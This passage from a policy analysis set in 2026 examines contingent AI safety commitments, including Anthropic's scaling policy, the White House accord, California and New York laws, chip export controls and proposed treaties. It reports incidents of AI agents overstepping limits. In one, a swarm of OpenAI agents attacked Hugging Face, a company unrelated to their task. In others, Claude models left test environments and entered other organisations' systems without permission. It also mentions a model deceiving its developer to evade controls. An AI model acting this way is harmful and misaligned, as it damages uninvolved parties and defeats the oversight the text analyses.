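Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 stated more clearly that the company may pause even when the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. To meet it, a model must now be able to replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, which is harder than significantly helping the team. But the weapon need only be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19, whereas the earlier threshold required far greater harm.

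Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated research. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress becomes twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. The second also requires that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase and that the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

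Doubling the pace means making two years of normal progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. A year at double the pace would therefore bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling the researchers' productivity might not double the pace, because twice the work doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

In August Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned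 towards thinking they hadn't. As with Argentina's growth figures, a small difference in an uncertain measurement decided whether the trigger was met.

On 10 November, in a filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Acting on a forecast avoids one weakness of Credit Suisse's trigger, because evidence of faster progress appears only after the research that caused it. But Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, and Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website.

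The finding is also hard to apply to duties that depend on a particular model. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met the threshold. Outside review is compulsory for reports covering a model that has crossed the threshold, so it's unclear whether that duty has begun. The condition about being in the lead also covers a model that Anthropic will "imminently develop", but it applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close.

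The threshold does call for the company's own plans for automated research, and Anthropic had already carried out part of such a plan. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons classifiers, almost three months early. It judged the system against what outside participants had found in its bug bounty programmes between April and September.

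In the November filing, the company was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had by then paused the general release of new advanced models. However, unless one of the conditions about competitors applies, the policy lets Anthropic end such a pause whenever it chooses.

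## The 2026 White House accord and the companies' slowdown pledges

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six companies made its safety promises jointly, whereas Anthropic had written its scaling policy alone. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). The American Presidency Project has archived the accord, which has one page of text and one page of signatures.

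### Four layers of control

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of controls and audits that the accord calls for. The accord gave no dates. The companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

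| Layer | What it must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems | Publish a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December |
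| External auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December, with no date for finishing the work |
| Independent committee of the board | Oversee the other three and make sure the company fixes any problems | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. None of the reported terms obliges the government to do anything. The companies got an informal benefit in return, because the accord gives Trump, who opposes new AI legislation, a reason to keep opposing it. But he didn't promise to block a law, and under the accord, its measures could still become "laws or regulations" later.

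The administration announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and when reporters asked about harm from AI, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that Trump did not mention the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC can sue a company that deceives the public about its own practices, so it is the natural agency to act on a broken public promise. Investors in a listed company can also sue over false statements. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor would therefore run a legal risk with or without the accord.

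A company that hired an undemanding auditor would run much less risk. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair because the December deadlines require each company to hire an auditor without specifying what qualifies one.

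### Almost nothing depends on an event

The four layers are ordinary promises that apply whatever the models turn out to be able to do, so a company that thinks the danger is remote has to set up the same committee as one that thinks it is close. This may be why the accord requires so little. Six companies with very different forecasts had to accept the same fixed duties, and any that the least worried company would accept were bound to be light.

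One term is contingent in a weak sense. If the internal team or the auditor finds a problem, the company must fix it. The finding is the trigger, so the company or an auditor it pays decides whether the trigger has occurred. The term sets no deadline for the repair, doesn't require the company to stop using the model in the meantime and provides no remedy if the company does nothing. The reference to future laws isn't a contingent commitment, because no stated event would oblige anyone to propose them.

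An executive order from June 2026 came closer to a contingent commitment. Under it, developers may give the government access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The trigger is whether a model counts as covered, and the review has a time limit, but participation is voluntary. In August the administration met the largest developers to clear up confusion about how it would treat frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that it kept the resulting rulebook private, which annoyed smaller labs. If the threshold for coverage is secret, the public can't tell whether a model has crossed it.

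### The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's pause

The accord's wording about hacking reflects an incident that summer, when a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had nothing to do with the agents' task. Amodei, who described the attack in September, says individual agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe.

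Other companies had similar incidents on a smaller scale. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed a testing incident. Many employees were worried too. By 28 July, 1,134 people had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a public statement by staff of frontier AI companies, 267 anonymously, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*.

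OpenAI paused its frontier training after the attack. Its Preparedness Framework was the closest thing to a written rule that could have required the pause. The April 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt development if a model reaches "critical" capability before the company has worked out adequate safeguards. For cybersecurity, that means roughly a model that can break into well-defended real systems without human help. Unless OpenAI judged that its agents had reached that level, the pause was voluntary and the company could end it when it chose.

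The attack showed what a group of agents would do unasked, which the framework's thresholds don't measure because they cover only what a model can do. A model well below the critical level can still attack a poorly defended target. No rule attached a consequence to the internal warnings that OpenAI's executives had dismissed. Duball recounts that company emails show the executives pressing for faster testing, which went ahead without enhanced security checks.

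Developers could add a trigger based on incidents. For example, if a model enters an outside system without permission, its developer would have to stop training larger models until an outside evaluator has explained what went wrong. An intrusion is easier to recognise than a capability because the victim usually has records of it. But this trigger would have fired at three of the accord's six signatories in 2026, and several times at Anthropic, mostly over minor cases. Developers would also have a strong reason not to report incidents if every report led to a halt. Requiring a full stop only for the worst incidents, and milder responses for the rest, would reduce both problems, but someone would have to rate each incident.

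### What a company can do alone

In the September essay, Amodei proposed three steps for slowing AI development, sorted by who has to take part.

The first step is for each developer to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step on its own, and by November Amodei had reported that evaluators had started work. The step goes well beyond the accord, under which a single visit by an auditor could be enough.

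In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify it. Amodei doesn't insist on this order. He concedes that some useful forms of the second step are "legally challenging" and need government support.

The main difficulty is antitrust law. The Sherman Act bars American competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact between rivals to hold back better products looks a lot like one. A safety motive is not a reliable defence. Companies can usually meet to share safety research and work on technical standards with less legal risk, and the accord provides for meetings of this sort. They may also lobby together for a law that slows all of them down. But if Anthropic and OpenAI agreed privately that each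 would wait 60 days before putting a new model to work, both customers and the government could sue them.

A president's encouragement wouldn't necessarily protect the companies from antitrust liability. In the 1930s, American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and argued in court that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940, in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil*, that informal approval gave no immunity, because the companies hadn't used the specific procedure Congress had set for granting it. A joint slowdown therefore needs a statute, or at least a formal process that the antitrust authorities accept. Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair of the task force that oversees the accord, would be a suitable person to ask about this because he has led the FTC.

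Antitrust law also affects contingent pledges. A developer worried about risk can protect itself from losing ground by promising to pause if its rivals do. But if several companies negotiate matching promises, a court may see an agreement to limit output. Each company can avoid this by announcing its own policy independently, but then the companies have no obligations to each other.

### Fourteen days, and sixty to ninety

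In his second essay, in November, Amodei proposed a law against what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. A developer that trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. An expert agency could extend the wait substantially.

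Anthropic also adopted a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it won't use that model in research on making future models more capable. This is a contingent commitment, and its fixed length makes it simple to carry out. The other terms are less developed, since Anthropic decides whether a model advances the frontier, hasn't attached a penalty, and describes the wait as an experiment.

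Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that this would cause a total delay of only 84 days. He assumes that six more generations of models would bring AI beyond Anthropic's control, and that no progress happens during the 14-day wait for each generation. He considers both assumptions generous to Anthropic.

By the same calculation, the waiting periods proposed for legislation would add 360 to 540 days. In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well. The legally required waits might therefore provide roughly the delay he wanted, while the voluntary ones might provide less than three months.

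The true delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers keep working during the wait with the previous model. Suppose the new model makes research s times as fast as before, and the wait lasts W days. The work lost is W × (s − 1), measured in days at the old speed. Once the wait is over the company works s times as fast, so it is behind by:

delay = W × (1 − 1/s)

| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
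|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 3 days | 14 days | 21 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

These speeds are invented, but the pattern suits the rule's purpose. The company loses little time to the wait while AI adds little to research, and the loss approaches the wait's full length as AI takes over the research. A developer that doubts AI will speed up its research much should therefore expect to lose little time by accepting a long wait. The formula also assumes that the company doesn't save up work for the day the wait ends.

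Anthropic separately delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group for which Lifland writes, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments, and its rivals aren't bound by the delay. The pledge is also tied to a date rather than a condition, so it doesn't establish when the company should next slow down.

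Amodei's reason for not going further alone is that he thinks stopping would be infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology could do great good. He also thinks a leading company can pull others towards safer practices. For instance, job candidates tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and those companies then take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a leading company also pushes its rivals to develop AI faster, and that Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low to make up for this.

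Häggström rejects the idea that a company's restraint should depend on its rivals. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so. That follows if a delay at one company delays the catastrophe. If rivals would cause the catastrophe at the same time anyway, the argument depends on whether stopping would alarm governments enough to make them act, and there is little evidence either way. The training delay is at least useful for its stated purpose, since Anthropic can spend six weeks on security whatever others do. But both measures will do little to slow the industry unless a law or a joint agreement follows.

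### Laws that hold companies to their own words

Trump has resisted federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said after the accord that earlier proposals from a House task force had been "rendered obsolete". The enforceable rules have come from California, New York and the European Union.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It also bars them from making materially false statements about that risk or how they manage it. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't dictate the framework's thresholds, so a company's own if-then commitment becomes a legal duty once it is in the framework. A signatory that copied its duties under the White House accord into its framework would make them enforceable under SB 53.

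But the company can still change the framework without anyone's consent, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 would therefore punish a developer for secretly ignoring its promise to pause, but generally not for openly withdrawing the promise in advance, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Companies also have a reason to write vague frameworks, since a precise promise is easier to break. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California implements the law will matter well beyond the state.

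SB 53 also includes a contingent duty, requiring developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face attack wouldn't qualify on that ground. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a company and the state could easily disagree about whether it does.

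New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but shortens the reporting time to 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Lawmakers first passed a stronger bill that would have prohibited releasing a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version follows California's approach.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but following it is a way to show compliance with the AI Act, which is binding. Companies that sign its safety chapter must define levels of risk in advance, state which they consider acceptable, and proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, though the Act still applies to it.

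| | Who can enforce it | Maximum penalty | Can the company change its own thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody | None | It contains no thresholds |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation | Yes, if it publishes a justification |
| RAISE Act | New York's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Yes, if it publishes a justification |
| EU AI Act and code | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, but the Commission can challenge the result |

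The size of the penalty matters because delay is expensive. If a developer would lose $100 million by holding back a model for a few weeks, and the authorities would detect and prove half of all violations, only a fine above $200 million would deter a violation. The American penalties are far below that, though bad publicity and lawsuits add to them. The EU maximum is higher, at $600 million for a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue.

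Private lawsuits may fill part of the gap. A class action over the Hugging Face attack accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer-crime law. According to Duball, the complaint also cites SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't use its agents' autonomy as a defense. Amodei wants new AI laws to preserve this kind of liability, so that a company that obeys every rule is still liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees, and both think that liability alone isn't enough. A large enough catastrophe may leave no victim able to sue and no defendant able to pay.

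Congress could still override the state laws, so a developer that makes a concession in return for state legislation may lose the law it bargained for. Amodei wants any federal bill to set a minimum that states can exceed. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI proposed in June that Congress turn recent and pending state laws into a federal framework, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism".

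### When the customer is also the government

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows another danger. In 2025 Anthropic won a defence contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and argued that a private supplier shouldn't decide how the armed forces may act within the law. Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions.

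An ordinary customer in that position can renegotiate or buy elsewhere, but the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private companies' output for national defence. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. The designation also threatened Anthropic's business with other defence contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

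Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for speaking publicly about the disagreement. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law while it considered the case. The courts therefore gave Anthropic partial protection, and only after the government had acted.

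This risk can cancel the gain from a contingent commitment. In the safeguard deal at the start, the developer received permits worth 30 for a promise it expected to cost 5, a gain of 25. Suppose the deal also lets officials declare the trigger met, and that misuse of this power in an unrelated quarrel would cost the developer 300. If the developer puts the chance of misuse above about 8% (25 ÷ 300), it should refuse the deal, even if it has no objection to the safeguard. Its estimate may depend on who is involved. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is now a vice chair of the task force that oversees the accord.

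Governments could lower the risk by limiting their own discretion. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, wants mandatory disclosure of any government attempt to restrict an AI model, a right to challenge it in court, and a power for Congress to overrule it. Disclosure would make it harder to present a commercial quarrel as a safety decision. Court review might take months, though, so officials would still need a way to impose a short emergency halt that expires on a set date unless a judge extends it.

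## Agreements about chips and computing power

Officials have less room for judgement when a rule depends on an amount of computing power. Advanced AI chips are physical goods that come from a handful of companies, so a government can count them and license each shipment. Capabilities are harder to measure, as Anthropic found with its biology tests, and a developer can't test a model until the model is at least partly trained.

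Training compute is also fairly easy to estimate. Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) arithmetic operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 30,000 H200s would perform about 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. An inspector who knew how many chips a developer had and how long they ran could tell whether the developer's figure was plausible.

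### Thresholds for training compute

Three sets of rules have used training compute as a trigger.

| Rule | Threshold, in operations | What a developer above it must do |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order of 2023, which Trump revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report its training plans, security measures and test results to the US government |
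| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶, including later fine-tuning | Publish reports on its models and, if its revenue exceeds $500 million, follow a published safety framework |
| The EU's AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, then assess and reduce the model's "systemic" risks |

In each case the developer does the first count, and the authorities can investigate afterwards. Checking a count is easier than checking a capability claim because buying and running chips creates purchase records and electricity bills.

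People have disputed whether compute is the right thing to measure. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill that also used the 10²⁶ threshold. He objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the threshold but imposed lighter duties. The threshold is easier to defend as a simple way to spare small developers from paperwork. Mistakes about which models it covers would be far more serious if crossing it meant a halt.

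The EU partly avoids the problem by letting either side contest the result. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing one, so the threshold mainly determines which side has to make the argument.

### How a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year. If that continued, a compute threshold of T₀ would have to fall to T₀ ÷ 3ᵗ after t years to cover models with the same capability. The table starts from a threshold of 10²⁶ and assumes that an hour on an H200 always costs $2.

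| Years after the law passes | Compute needed for the same capability | Cost of the training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | $140 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | $47 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $16 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $5 million |

After three years, a developer could match the model that lawmakers had worried about while using less than 4% of the computing power set as the threshold. Because the largest training runs keep growing, the threshold would also become too low to single out frontier models, like the limits in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI.

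Lawmakers can update the compute threshold. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend changes every year from 2027, and the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold. But lowering a threshold brings more developers under the rules, and a rule that covered every $5 million training run would apply to many start-ups and some universities.

Developers can also split training across several models. Suppose a company trains three specialist models with 6 × 10²⁵ operations each and sells them as one service that sends each question to the right specialist. The company has used 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, but no single model has crossed California's threshold. The EU's rules close a different gap by counting the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data. Neither California nor the EU counts the compute a model uses to answer questions, although a model that works longer on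 a problem often gives a better answer.

### Chips for the Gulf states

American chip deals with the Gulf states control who gets computing power. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced plans for a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi during Trump's visit in May 2025, according to Hancock's *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (2026). That November, the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to two state-backed companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Humain had said the same day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so Washington could still withhold many more chips if it objected to the companies' behaviour.

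G42 said it would run the chips under a compliance system that follows Commerce Department guidelines. Its chief executive also promised to match in the United States whatever the company builds in the UAE, according to AI Spectrum India's *G42 receives U.S. approval for advanced AI chip exports*.

In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, loosened the terms so that UAE government bodies and a list of approved companies no longer need licences for advanced chips. Everyone else in the country still does. The approved companies include Amazon, Apple and xAI, as Freifeld reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026). BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE and judges new applicants partly on their compliance records, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment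 for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

The approval of G42 and its subsidiary Core42 expires after 270 days, on 6 April 2027, unless they become US-headquartered companies or apply again, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*. This puts the burden on the companies, because BIS doesn't have to prove a breach to end the approval. Anyone can check where a company has its headquarters, but moving the headquarters wouldn't by itself change who uses the chips in Abu Dhabi.

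The loudest dispute is over a sentence about MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX but stated no condition, so outsiders cannot tell whether any later approval was earned. MGX had used a digital currency from a company linked to Trump's family to make a $2 billion investment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the export rule.

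### Licensed sales to China

Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse to license chips as powerful as the H200 for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review, if the exporter certifies that it meets a list of conditions:

- The chip's processing performance and memory speed are below set ceilings.
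- American customers won't face delays, and production for China won't displace production for them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau don't exceed half of its shipments to US customers.
- The buyer screens its own customers to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.

An independent American laboratory with no financial interest in any party to the sale must test a sample from each shipment inside the United States. But the lab checks only the chip's technical performance, which is the easiest condition to verify and the least controversial. BIS relies on the exporter's certificate and any checks it makes itself to verify the buyer's screening of its customers.

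The US government also collects money from these sales. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain weaker chips sold in China. Lawyers pointed out that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the 2018 export-control law bars fees for licence applications. For the H200, the administration instead set a 25% tariff on chips entering the United States on their way to China. The chips are made in Taiwan and pass through the United States only because the rule requires testing there. These payments give the government a financial reason to find that an exporter has met the conditions.

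Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing then restricted the imports. It licensed them case by case and required each buyer to keep most of its allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

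Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If the tariff applied to the full sale price, the government's share would have been $600 million. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said shipments had stopped but did not explain why. The company also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast, according to Betz (2026), *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

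An export licence permits sales without obliging anyone to buy. The American rule set detailed conditions for the seller and the customer but none for the Chinese government, which wants China to depend less on American technology. If Washington was counting on the revenue, or on keeping Chinese developers reliant on Nvidia, it was doing so without any promise from Beijing.

### Renting the same chips abroad

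A Chinese developer that couldn't import a chip could often rent one in another country. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling access to computing power over a network isn't an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley. The export rules would therefore apply if a company trained a model on chips in Shanghai, but not if it trained the same model on the same type of chip in Malaysia.

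A rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting around the controls in this way, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip power. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s, which would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations at 40% of peak speed.

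A developer could get around a limit on each site by splitting the work among several. If a Chinese developer rented 700 H200s from each of 20 data centres, every site would be under the limit, but the 14,000 chips together could perform 10²⁶ operations in about seven months. Training across distant sites used to be impractical because the chips exchange so much data. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described a method that needs about 500 times less communication.

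BIS anticipated some of this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds together "linked" data centres, meaning sites networked to share resources and work as one. The rule also covers chips whose owner later changes how they are used. But if 20 separate companies own the sites and the customer's own software connects them, lawyers could argue about whether the sites are linked, and a supplier might know about only one.

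Suppliers and data-centre operators must make the first checks. Centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule exempts recommendation systems for shopping and social media. It also requires licences for chips going to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore. US-headquartered companies are exempt from those licences if they file monthly reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence rules.

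BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, and an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this had never happened before. A more practical dispute is about whether earlier deployments were legal. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements on this "contestable". If BIS can now treat those deployments as violations, data-centre operators will be less willing to rely on its published positions.

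### A treaty to halt training

Unlike export rules, which one government can impose on others, a treaty requires the consent of the governments it restricts. Some researchers want a treaty whose restrictions take effect only if AI becomes dangerous enough. Otto Barten and colleagues at the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2024. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once national AI safety institutes decided that AI was too close to escaping human control. In a 2025 paper, Barten, Rebecca Scholefield and Samuel Martin added a compute threshold above which developers would face audits and a network of the institutes could pause their work.

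The treaty would have allowed current AI to continue, since the authors judged it to be far below the danger point. It would also have allowed more general systems if their developers showed that the annual risk of losing control was below a level such as 0.002%, which the authors compared to the standard for nuclear reactors.

Nobody knows how to show that an advanced AI model would cause fewer than 0.00002 losses of control per year. To show this from experience with 95% confidence, developers would need about 150,000 model-years without a loss of control (3 ÷ 0.00002). Reactor engineers instead combine the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but AI researchers have no comparable figures for a model. Requiring developers to meet this limit would probably lead either to a ban on all advanced models or to optimistic estimates that no one could check.

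Critics also complain that the treaty lets countries race towards dangerous capabilities and then relies on them to stop. If the institutes recognised the danger late, the halt would come after a dangerous model had already been trained. And although the institutes are independent of the companies, they belong to governments. Washington would depend on a Chinese institute's findings about Chinese models, much as Argentina's creditors depended on Argentina's own statistics.

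Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligent AI an extreme danger, proposed a stricter agreement in November 2025. Its limits would apply from the start, without a trigger. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. A hidden cluster just under that size would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

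This design doesn't depend on recognising the danger in time, but it gives up the advantage of a contingent commitment, because a government that puts the risk at 5% would have to accept all the restrictions immediately. The agreement therefore has little chance unless the major powers become much more alarmed. The proposal would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, since such research would make a fixed limit on computing power less effective over time. Enforcing that restriction would require far more intrusive surveillance than counting chips.

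Both treaties need a way to verify limits on training. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, suggested that chips could occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on. The developer would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would rerun parts of the training to see whether they got the same snapshots. Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips rather than all of them. If 1% of a country's chips had taken part in a forbidden run, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

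That calculation works only if the inspectors draw their sample from a complete list of chips. Shavit therefore proposed tracking chips from the factory onwards, which would be hard for the millions already sold and for any that a country makes in secret. The chips would also need software that their owners couldn't alter. Developers would worry that inspectors might steal their methods.

### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

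Even a verified treaty may fail if one country expects to become powerful enough to ignore it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could persuade adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Adversaries who weren't persuaded might attack to stop the United States from building such AI.

A state can make a promise more credible by exposing itself to a penalty for breaking it. A public promise, for example, puts the state's reputation at risk. Patell and Guest see two problems with this. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country with overwhelming power, so an aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it had that power. A sincere government might also be replaced, or change its mind once domination became possible. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to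 an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit.

The other approach is to make the feared action difficult or impossible. Options include designing hardware so that AI systems lack certain capabilities, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern models, and changing who can authorise the models' use. Some options rely on technology that doesn't exist yet.

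Patell and Guest think restraint would be very hard to prove if everyone were certain that America was about to gain decisive power. In practice, adversaries would be unsure, which would make reassurance easier. Suppose a rival would lose 1,000 if America dominated it and 300 if it started a war to prevent this. It would prefer war only if it put the chance of domination above 30%. If it were certain that America would get decisive power, America would have to convince it that the chance of misuse was below 30%. But suppose the rival thinks that decisive power is 50% likely to be possible and that, if so, America is 60% likely to get it first. The chance of domination is then at most 30%, even if the rival is sure that America would misuse its power, so a little reassurance could be enough to keep the peace.

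These numbers leave out everything else that might deter or provoke a war, but they suggest that governments should make promises of restraint early, while rivals are still unsure who will lead.

### Iran and penalties that return by default

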